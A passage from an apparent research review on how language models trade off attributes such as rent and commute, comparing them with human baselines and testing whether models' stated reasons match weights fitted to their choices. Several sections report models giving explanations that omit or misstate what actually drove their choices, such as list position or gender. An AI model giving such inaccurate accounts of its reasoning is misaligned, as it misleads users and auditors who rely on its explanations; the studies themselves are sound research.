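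Some newer results suggest a more gradual response to price. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna shop from pictures of store shelves on behalf of simulated households. When half of the products changed price by 20%, purchases changed by about 1.1% for every 1% change in price. Most of this response remained when they removed the part of the simulation that automatically adjusts purchases for price. If every simulated shopper had taken the cheapest product, a 20% change would have moved many products from always chosen to never chosen.

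However, an average over many shoppers can hide individual cutoffs. If one household's limit for coffee is €5, another's is €6 and a third's is €7, total sales fall gradually as the price rises, although each household stops buying all at once. Kim and colleagues also mixed three models in the same population. Repeating the price changes for one household and one model would show whether the response is still gradual.

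## Comparing a model's tradeoffs with people's

If a model values a minute of commuting at €10 of monthly rent, we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing what tenants would pay. Many researchers therefore compare models with a *human baseline*, the answers of people given the same or very similar choices. This comparison is difficult because people differ from one another and often contradict themselves.

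### Designing a human baseline

The cleanest way to compare a model with people is to give both the same choices. Using published values is cheaper than running a new survey, and the hotel and driving studies described earlier both did this. But a gap between GPT-4o and American drivers from a 2001 study could come from inflation or a reworded question, and a match could occur because the published results were in the training data. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) used both kinds of baseline in *Using LLMs for Market Research*. They compared a GPT model's willingness to pay for toothpaste features with results from a published 2020 survey, then ran five product surveys of their own, each with about 300 Americans, and asked the model nearly the same questions.

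The people in the comparison also have to represent the right population. Brand and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and their sample was younger and better educated than Americans in general. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups.

In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) point out that a simulated panel can contain the wrong people or give the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting helps if the panel has too many young city dwellers, but not if the model overstates what they would pay. A close overall match can hide wrong answers for a particular group. In one study they cite, simulated and real political answers correlated at 0.90 or more overall, but at only about 0.02 among political independents.

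Researchers also have to decide whether the model should match the average person, the spread of preferences in the population or one individual. Even the average can be calculated in different ways. Suppose an extra €100 of rent makes Anna 10 percentage points less likely to take an apartment, and a 20-minute shorter commute makes her 10 points more likely to take it. She values the shorter commute at €100. For Ben the figures are 2 and 8 points, so he values the shorter commute at €400. The average of their two values is €250. But if a researcher pools their answers, €100 of rent lowers the chance of taking the apartment by 6 points and the shorter commute raises it by 9, which gives a value of €150. Anna counts for more in the pooled figure because her choices respond more to rent.

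In most surveys, people choose for themselves, while an assistant often chooses for someone it knows little about. Asking people to pick an apartment for a stranger, using the same short description that the model gets, would provide a closer baseline.

People and the model should also have the same information about the attributes, because people choose differently depending on what they know. In *Implicit Task Structure Guides Multi-Attribute Decision Making in Naturalistic Contexts*, Kara, Jagadish and colleagues gave 123 people everyday problems written by language models. When the order of importance of the attributes was known, a rule that used only one attribute described people's choices best. When only the direction of each attribute's effect was known, a rule that weighted all attributes equally described them best. The top-item rule that Hosseini and colleagues found in models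 therefore seems less strange, although the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

### When less noise looks like different priorities

Suppose a tenant puts a weight of 1 on every €100 of monthly rent and 2 on every 20 minutes of commuting, while a model puts weights of 5 and 10 on them. Both value the 20 minutes at €200 of monthly rent. Apartment B costs €100 more than A and is 20 minutes closer to work, so B scores 1 point higher than A for the tenant and 5 points higher for the model. According to the logit formula, the tenant chooses B 73% of the time and the model 99%.

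B is therefore ahead of A by 46 percentage points for the tenant and by 99 for the model. It looks as if the model cares about twice as much about the commute, but it has the same priorities and less noise. The opposite mistake is also possible. A second model with weights of 3 and 4 chooses B 73% of the time, exactly like the tenant, but values the 20 minutes at only €133. Changing B's rent while A stays at €900 reveals both mistakes. These are the shares choosing B:

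| B's rent | Tenant (weights 1 and 2) | First model (5 and 10) | Second model (3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 99% | 73% |
| €1,100 | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| €1,200 | 27% | 1% | 1% |

Comparing exchange rates instead of choice rates avoids both mistakes, but it requires several pairs of options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that a single choice between two options can't distinguish a strong preference from low noise.

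The simplest way to estimate the noise is to ask each question twice. Suppose someone flips a coin for a share *n* of their answers and otherwise follows a fixed preference. If they choose the first and second options equally often overall, the correlation between the two rounds of answers is (1 − *n*)², because a pair of answers agrees more often than chance only when neither was a coin flip. A correlation of 0.49 therefore means that *n* is 0.30.

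Another method fits one set of weights to people's and the model's answers together, with a single number multiplying all of the model's weights. If separate weights fit no better, there is no sign that the model's priorities differ from people's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a more detailed version for games about shared resources. It estimates a model's priorities together with its random lapses, its habit of repeating earlier actions and its limited planning, because a failure to plan ahead could otherwise look like a lack of concern for the future.

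In the published web-shop experiments, the average effect was larger for the models than for the 30 people, but noise may account for part of that difference.

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated six published studies of political choices with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of a real one and saw the same options. The models' effects often had the same direction as people's, but usually not the same size in percentage points. In a study of climate agreements, the models' effects correlated strongly with people's but differed greatly in size, which could be explained by a difference in how noisy the choices were. In a study of political candidates, the correlation was often weak, which suggests different priorities, unless the human effects were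 too small to measure well.

Even when researchers compare exchange rates, firm but opposite preferences within a group look like noise. Researchers need repeated answers from the same person to tell disagreement from inconsistency.

### Choosing between whole lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) collected such repeated answers and compared exchange rates as well as choices. Participants read pairs of short life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Each of the 28 basic stories described a fictional person's work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers randomly varied the age at death between 60 and 90, raised or lowered the household income by up to a third, and varied the year of death. They also added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to some stories. They could therefore estimate how much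 income people would give up for a longer life without asking them to judge small risks of dying.

In spring 2025, about 3,000 Americans on Prolific each made six choices between two options. About 2,200 of them made six more in a second round, including one they had already seen. The researchers weighted the answers to match US adults by age, gender, race, education and income. The weighted data contain 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it that it was an adult American. It could not have memorized the human results, because they were still unpublished. Because of the instruction, the study measures how well GPT-5.4 imitates Americans rather than what it would choose by default for a user.

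Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first, so it predicted people's choices better than another person's answer did. This is partly because GPT-5.4 was less noisy. People repeated their own choice about four weeks later 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choice 92% of the time without reasoning and 94% with it. By the formula above, people answered at random 30% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 9% of the time without reasoning and 6% with it. Some people may have changed their minds during those weeks, and the formula counts those changes as noise.

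With the noise removed, the researchers estimate that on average 80% of people prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other. Their estimates imply the following limits on predicting one person's choice:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of what most people prefer | 71% |
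| The same person's earlier choice | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of what that person prefers | 85% |

GPT-5.4 comes close to 71% agreement, the best possible result for a predictor that uses only the majority's preference. Going from 71% to 85% would require information about the individual, but giving the model such information barely helped. Agreement stayed between 66% and 68% whether the researchers supplied only each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or also their attitudes to money, risk and living a long life.

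These limits also help explain why none of the models Hung and colleagues tested reached the score of 0.7 they required for matching individual choices in any study. If political choices are as noisy as choices between lives, even a model that knew the majority's preference perfectly would barely reach 0.7.

GPT-5.4 did not reproduce the spread of human preferences. Two people disagreed on 39% of the pairs, while two answers from GPT-5.4 differed on 8% or less. Abdel Haq and colleagues were not trying to match the spread, but a company that simulated a thousand customers this way would see far too much agreement.

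The exchange rates are the most direct test of whether the model has the same priorities as people. This table shows GPT-5.4's results relative to people's, so 1 would be an exact match:

| | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of a longer life, in income | 1.44 | 2.26 |
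| Value of avoiding hardship at work, in income | 0.68 | 1.75 |

When it answered directly, GPT-5.4 would give up more income than people would for a longer life, even though it responded 27% more strongly to income. After a correction for the estimated share of random answers, its response to income is about the same as people's, and its response to length of life is about 40% stronger.

If people would give up 10% of their income for a certain number of extra years, GPT-5.4 would give up about 14% when answering directly and 21% after reasoning. The researchers count the 14% figure as consistent with people's because the difference is within the margin of error, but that margin is wide, running from just below the human value to 91% above it. The difference after reasoning is too large to be chance.

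Reasoning therefore made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices but worse at matching this exchange rate, so improving one doesn't always improve the other. Newer models weren't always closer to people either. GPT-4o's value for a longer life was 5% below the human value, GPT-4o mini's was 72% below and o3's was 42% above.

GPT-5.4 matched people better on the value of each basic story as a whole. The values people put on the 28 stories explained 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's direct answers, and the model's answers put about the same income value on differences between stories as people did. GPT-5.4's answers seem to reflect well which lives Americans find appealing, but less exactly how many dollars they would give up for another year.

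### Models as stand-in customers

Companies would like to run such studies on models instead of customers. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe made an early attempt in the first version of their paper, from March 2023. In their pilot, an early GPT model's responses implied a willingness to pay $3.40 for fluoride in toothpaste, close to the $3.27 in the published survey. The match did not hold with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose value was $4.42 in the same design and $8.20 in a later one that added flavors and more combinations of brands. People's value in the survey matching the later design was $2.60.

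The results for other features were mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied values for laptop storage and memory that were 64% to 90% of people's, but a negative value for the MacBook brand, which people liked. Its answers also favored pancake-flavored toothpaste, which people would have paid about $7 to avoid. Training the model further on people's answers about ordinary toothpaste, a method called *fine-tuning*, corrected this preference. However, fine-tuning on answers about laptops made most of its estimates for tablets worse.

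GPT-3.5 Turbo also exaggerated the differences between groups. People with household incomes below $50,000 valued a gigabyte of laptop memory at $17.80, and those with incomes above $150,000 valued it at $19.40. The model's figures were −$4.40 for the lower-income group and $99.60 for the higher-income group. The $99.60 figure isn't a meaningful willingness to pay, because the simulated high earners preferred higher prices.

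The paper's conclusions have become more cautious. In October 2025, Brand and colleagues still described the estimates as "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In April 2026, they called the estimates "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and recommended using models to supplement surveys, not replace them.

Some researchers now build a separate agent for each customer, often called a *digital twin*. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Each member's agent ran on GPT-5.1 and looked up relevant posts before answering. To test the agents, they found 163 comments in which a member preferred one version of a feature, such as one type of screen panel, to another. For each comment, they let the agent see only earlier posts.

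They report an accuracy of 87.73%, although their counts of 149 right and 14 wrong give 91%. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but that is a weak comparison because many members may have the same favorites, which GPT-5.1 might have guessed without reading any posts.

The test also didn't involve tradeoffs. Someone's preference for one panel over another doesn't show how much resolution they would give up to get it. Xuan and colleagues then had the agents choose between whole monitors and found that panel type and resolution mattered most, but they acknowledge that they never compared these choices with those of the 200 members. The monitors had no prices, so the choices can't be used to estimate willingness to pay.

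Other results for digital twins are less encouraging. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which each twin was given at least 500 of a person's earlier answers, but the correlation between the twins' new answers and the people's was only 0.20. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites another in which twins given extensive survey data were no more accurate than twins given only demographics. The Reddit agents may have had an easier task, since members of a monitor forum often write about the features in the test.

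Combining a small survey with many model answers looks more promising. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, tested this on tens of thousands of customers' choices between delivery options. They kept 10% of the human answers and tried to recover the weights of the full sample. Uncorrected model choices gave slightly less accurate weights than the 10% alone. The weights became clearly more accurate when the researchers used the 10% to estimate and correct for the difference between the model's choices and people's. *Large Language Models for Market Research* takes a similar approach. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), one method of this kind improved efficiency by 25% to 80% in two conjoint studies.

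### Should an agent choose as people do?

A simulated customer is useful only if it chooses like real ones. There is a weaker case for matching people when an assistant spends a user's money. If a user asks for an apartment and says nothing else, the assistant still has to make tradeoffs, and those that tenants usually accept are a better first guess than whatever the model happened to learn in training. A human baseline can also reveal tradeoffs that few users would want, such as accepting a five-hour wait in exchange for about €1.

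The main objection to using people's choices as the standard is that they contain mistakes. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of people who believe life is priceless and still don't wear a seat belt. They also say they can't yet be certain whether models recover people's preferences or copy their biases. An assistant that imitated people perfectly would be swayed by defaults and decoys. In the basket game used by Cherep and colleagues, people scored below the best strategy, so a user would be better off with an agent that played well than one that played like a person.

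The random term in a logit covers both people's mistakes and everything the researcher left out, so it isn't always clear whether an agent should copy it. The tenant with weights of 1 and 2 takes apartment A 27% of the time, although B is better by the tenant's own weights. If those choices are mistakes, an agent with the same exchange rate and less noise would do better by choosing B more reliably. But if the tenant sometimes chooses A because B is on a loud street, an agent that always books B would be wrong. Repeating the same pair helps to tell these cases apart, because someone with a lasting reason for choosing A should choose it again.

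Matching the spread of human preferences is useful for simulating a market but not for advising one person. Suppose 80% of tenants prefer option B, 20% prefer option A, and the assistant can't tell which tenants prefer which. If it always recommends B, it is wrong for 20% of users. If it recommends B 80% of the time to match the spread, it is wrong for 32%. However, always following the majority may repeatedly give poor recommendations to a user with unusual priorities. Asking that user a question or two would help more than a better estimate of the average preference.

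People's exchange rates also depend on how much money they have. A poor tenant may accept a long commute to save €50 because they need the money, not because their time matters less. An assistant helping that tenant choose an apartment should take the budget into account. But if a city used the same exchange rates to decide which neighborhoods get faster buses, it would favor richer neighborhoods.

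Human averages are most useful as a default for users the assistant knows nothing about. As soon as a user says what they want, the assistant should follow that instead.

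## Checking a model's stated reasons against its choices

An assistant that recommends an apartment usually gives a reason. Suppose it tells a tenant that it picked the apartment for its size, when the short commute actually decided the choice. A tenant who works from home would have rejected that reason, but never sees it. Researchers can check such explanations against weights fitted to the model's choices, which estimate how much each attribute mattered without relying on what the model says about itself.

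### Two accounts of one choice

Apartment F, from the comparison of decision rules, costs slightly more than apartment E but is larger and closer to work. In the weighted sum, rent reduces F's lead over E by 0.4, while the commute adds 1.8 and size adds 0.5. The *fitted driver* of a choice is the attribute that adds most to the chosen apartment's lead, here the commute. The researcher then asks the model which attribute mattered most. If it answers "size", its stated reason doesn't match the fitted driver.

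To find out which account is better, the researcher changes the apartments and asks again. If both have the same commute, F leads by only 0.1, and its chance of being chosen under the logit formula falls from 87% to 52%. If both have the same size instead, F still leads by 1.4, and its chance falls only to 80%. If size had been decisive, equalizing size would have the larger effect. The test needs many pairs because the model may choose F after both changes in any one pair.

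An attribute's weight is how much it generally counts across a model's choices, while a driver is an attribute that decided one particular choice. Rent could have the largest weight and still hardly affect a choice in which the two rents are almost the same. The questions "What matters most to you?" and "What decided this?" can therefore have different correct answers.

Researchers fitted weights to people's judgments long before language models existed. In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik described people as judging things they can't observe directly through a "lens" of imperfect cues, such as today's temperature when predicting the weather (Brunswik Society, 2025). His student Kenneth Hammond applied this *lens model* to clinical judgments. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes that application as the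 precursor of much work on *policy capturing*, in which a judge rates many cases and a regression estimates the weight of each cue. A history from the Brunswik Society (2022) credits Joe Ward with suggesting regression to "capture the policy of a single rater".

Researchers soon recognized that such a regression can reproduce judgments without describing the thinking behind them. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, named this kind of model "paramorphic". *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for a study of doctors, likewise treats the weights as showing which cues affected a judgment but not necessarily what the doctor was thinking.

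### How often the named attribute matches

Freedman and Toni applied this method to choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers gave the model a goal, such as the best outcome for patients over five years, and asked for its choice and the most important attribute in one line, for example "A. Safety." For each language model and theme, they fitted a logit to 400 pairs and tested it on 100 new ones.

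The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, more than equal weights or tallying did, but the attribute that the model named matched the fitted driver only 61.0% of the time. These are the averages over the three themes, in percent:

| Model | Choices predicted: little or no reasoning | Choices predicted: more reasoning | Named attribute matched: little or no reasoning | Named attribute matched: more reasoning |
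|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 85.5 | 69.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.6 | 80.2 | 47.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.4 | 81.5 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 77.1 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 43.6 |

With more reasoning, the first three models named the fitted driver more often in every theme, although their choices were slightly harder to predict. Ministral named it less often, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model, so reasoning may not be the cause.

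The 61.0% also understates how often the model's stated reason matches the driver. Freedman and Toni took the driver from the choice that the fitted weights predicted, even in the fifth of cases where the model chose the other option. In those cases, the driver favors the option the model rejected, so a model explaining its own choice would normally name something else. If none of those cases matched, the stated reason matched the driver in about 76% of the rest.

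The models didn't name attributes at random. In the versions with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, they named it in only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers. This was an easy test, though, because a thicker border obviously doesn't help patients.

Some of the mismatch comes from unstable answers. Freedman and Toni collected twelve answers about each pair of options. Two answers about the same pair agreed on the option 73% of the time and on the attribute given as the reason 62% of the time. When the stated reason changes this often, it can't match the same driving attribute every time.

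### Taking the attribute away

For the next test, Freedman and Toni used GPT-5 mini on drugs, Qwen on policies and Ministral on software, all with little or no reasoning. They either deleted an attribute from both descriptions or set it to "medium" in both. In 314 cases the model had named a different attribute from the fitted driver. The table shows how often its choice changed in these cases:

| Change to both options | Applied to the fitted driver | Applied to the named attribute |
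|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to "medium" | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When a model's stated reasons disagreed with the account fitted to its choices, the fitted account was the better guide to what would change the choice. Deleting an attribute to test this could lead the model to guess the missing value, but setting the attribute to "medium" instead avoids that problem and gave a similar result.

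Some choices would have changed even with no attribute removed. Across all the models, two answers about the same unaltered pair disagreed on the choice 27% of the time. The three combinations in this test may have been more consistent, but the 30.6% for the named attribute could still be mostly noise. Noise affects both columns, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

In another experiment, two models chose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital, described by six attributes. Making the plans equal on one attribute changed the choice in 9% to 24% of cases, depending on the attribute and model, and changed the stated reason in 17% to 43%. Freedman and Toni conclude that reasons are less stable than choices, but good explanations should change more often than choices in this test. If a model named threat reduction and the plans no longer differ on it, the model should give a different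 reason even if it still prefers the same plan.

### What the reasons leave out

Every attribute in those drug descriptions, apart from the deliberately irrelevant ones, was a good reason for a choice. A model's explanations face a harder test when something that should not matter influences its choice. In the hotel study by Baig and colleagues, the five hotels appeared in random order, so a model had no good reason to favor the first one. The models named a hotel and then explained the choice in one or two sentences.

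The researchers searched 35,223 of these reasons for keywords and counted how often each attribute came up. They compared the counts with each attribute's share of the total effect on recommendations. For example, a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.65 percentage points, and the sum of each attribute's largest effect was 88.73 points, so the rating's share was 35.7%. For each of the twelve models, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the attributes come in the same order on both measures and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69.

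The reasons were therefore broadly accurate, with some exceptions. List position accounted for 4.1% of the total effect but came up in at most 0.7% of reasons. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4%, but the models rarely mentioned it. Whether the hotel belonged to a chain accounted for only 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons.

Failing to mention position is a serious omission mainly for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was about 26 percentage points more likely to recommend a hotel when that hotel was listed first. A user who read that the hotel had excellent reviews and a fair price would not have known that its position affected the recommendation. Position hardly affected the choices of most of the twelve models, so leaving it out of their explanations mattered little.

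The evidence that models exaggerate the role of brand is weaker. A keyword count doesn't distinguish "because it is independent" from "although it is part of a chain", and a model may mention the chain only to describe the hotel. The 2.0% is also an average over different travelers. For a couple who cared about sustainability, belonging to a chain counted against a hotel as much as an extra $16.50 a night, so explanations that mentioned the brand may have been accurate for them. Belonging to a chain made no clear difference for business travelers.

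Since the models gave their choice first, they could have invented their reasons afterwards. When Baig and colleagues asked for the reason first, the models chose in nearly the same way, with the effects of the attributes changing by at most 0.8 percentage points. We can't tell from this whether the reasons became more accurate.

### General principles and particular choices

Researchers can also ask for a principle before showing the model any options. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions on subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, each in 11 wordings, and compared the answers with the models' choices in 124 concrete scenarios. If a model supports a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) but follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), the deviation is the difference, 0.32. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.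 Claude 3.7 Sonnet made choices in the scenarios but stayed neutral in about 84% of its answers to the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

A model's explanation can leave out the cause of its choice. When GPT-4.1 played Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, it preferred a very attractive woman earning $70,000 to an average-looking woman earning $90,000. When it played Kate, who has the same looks and income, it chose the average-looking man with the higher salary. The two scenarios differed only in the people's genders, but GPT-4.1 explained Kate's choice by compatibility and financial stability and didn't mention gender. That explanation seems reasonable on its own, and the omission is noticeable only when Kate's choice is compared with Peter's.

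The average deviations are harder to interpret. The general question in this example was whether *people* put attractiveness before financial success, so the model's answer was a belief about people, not its own preference. In another example, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but wouldn't swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the principle, but someone could consistently accept the first trade and refuse the second. A general principle doesn't specify how much of one thing to give up for another, just as an assistant can't work out how much a tenant will pay from "the commute matters more than the rent".

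There are also only five or six scenarios per question on average, so a model that supported a principle half the time in both kinds of question would show an average deviation of roughly 0.2 by chance.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) fitted weights to 600 old loan decisions from a German credit dataset and to five models' decisions about the same applicants. They then compared the models' fitted weights with how important the models rated each attribute. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. Its fitted relative weight on that status was 0.15, close to the 0.13 in the original decisions, and fell to 0.03 when the prompt described the policy behind those decisions. An auditor who relied on the model's own ratings could therefore misjudge how much foreign-worker status affected its decisions.

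The study mainly tested whether models weigh cues as an organization does. In 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the similarity between the models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, where 1 means the same relative weights. Models with more similar weights predicted the court's decisions better. In the loan decisions, no model's similarity was above 0.06 without guidance.

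### Self-knowledge or a good guess?

A model can correctly name the attribute that influenced its choice without using any information about how it chose. Most people looking for a drug care about efficacy, so "efficacy" is a good guess at the reason for almost any choice of drug.

Morris and colleagues tested this possibility in people. They showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for estimating that person's weights accurately. The choosers, who weren't paid for accuracy, still estimated their own weights better. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was higher for choosers than for observers, by 0.17 in the rental-home study and 0.25 in the film study. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't infer.

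Freedman and Toni ran a rough equivalent for models. In a new conversation, they asked the same model to score how decisive each difference between the options was, without choosing between them. The attribute with the strongest score matched the fitted driver 61.3% of the time, about as often as the attribute named alongside a choice (61.0%). The reason given with a choice may therefore reflect only a general assessment of what matters. A different model would be a better observer, however, because the same model may have the same tendencies in both conversations.

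In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled out guessing by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and drew five weights between −100 and 100 for each, so Macbeth might, for example, prefer low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights in the training data.

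In separate conversations, the trained models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute for each character. These reports correlated with the weights fitted to the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models had therefore gained information about their own weights that they couldn't have inferred from common sense.

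After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Guessing is harder to rule out for the new characters, because the preferences a model imagines for them probably follow common sense.

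Imprecise reports can produce these correlations. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gives only the direction of each preference, such as "high ceilings are good", can reach a correlation of about 0.87. The models' reports may have reflected Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings but not how much floor space he would give up for a low one. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting at all, since training a model to make certain choices could also train it to describe them.

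### When a mismatch doesn't mean a false reason

The model and the researcher may mean different things by the same word. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated those answers. On average, stated values and ratings were almost unrelated when the researchers measured the valued qualities with features of the text, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions of the same qualities. Such misunderstandings are less likely with rent in euros than with "safety" or "good value", which in a hotel recommendation could refer to the price, the rating or both.

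"Important" is also ambiguous, since it can mean important in general or decisive in a particular choice. In three of Freedman and Toni's eight model settings, when the two options were identical on an attribute, models still gave it a positive score for decisiveness nearly 90% of the time. An attribute can't decide between options that don't differ on it, so those models were partly reporting what matters in general. They did give identical attributes lower scores, about 0.3 compared with 0.6 for attributes that differed.

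The fitted driver is inferred from a formula that may be wrong. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives. One let the step from low to high count for more or less than two single steps, and the other estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences. The first gave the same driver as the original formula in 96% of cases and the second in 93%, and the match with the named attribute stayed at 60% to 61%. These results support the original formula, but it still failed to predict a fifth of the choices. If a model sometimes decides by efficacy and sometimes by safety, average weights can give the wrong driver for a choice that the model explained correctly.

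Asking models which rule they used, as well as how they weighted the attributes, would help. Morris and colleagues asked people which of three common shortcuts they had used, and 35% to 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance. Researchers could ask models the same question and check the answers using pairs of options for which the rules predict different choices.

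Even with the right formula, naming one attribute describes a choice poorly when two contribute almost equally. If the commute adds 1.8 to F's lead and size adds 1.7, "size" is a fair answer even though the fitted driver is the commute. Freedman and Toni sorted their cases by the gap between the two largest contributions, this time using the model's actual choice to find the driver. The model named an attribute other than the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, but in only 11.0% of the quarter with the largest. Close calls therefore account for much of the disagreement, but some remains even where one attribute clearly stood out.

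It would be better to ask the model about the tradeoff itself. If it recommends option F, a researcher can ask how high F's rent would have to be for it to recommend option E instead. The researcher can then test the explanation directly by raising the rent to that figure in a new conversation, without relying on a statistical estimate of what drives the model's choices.
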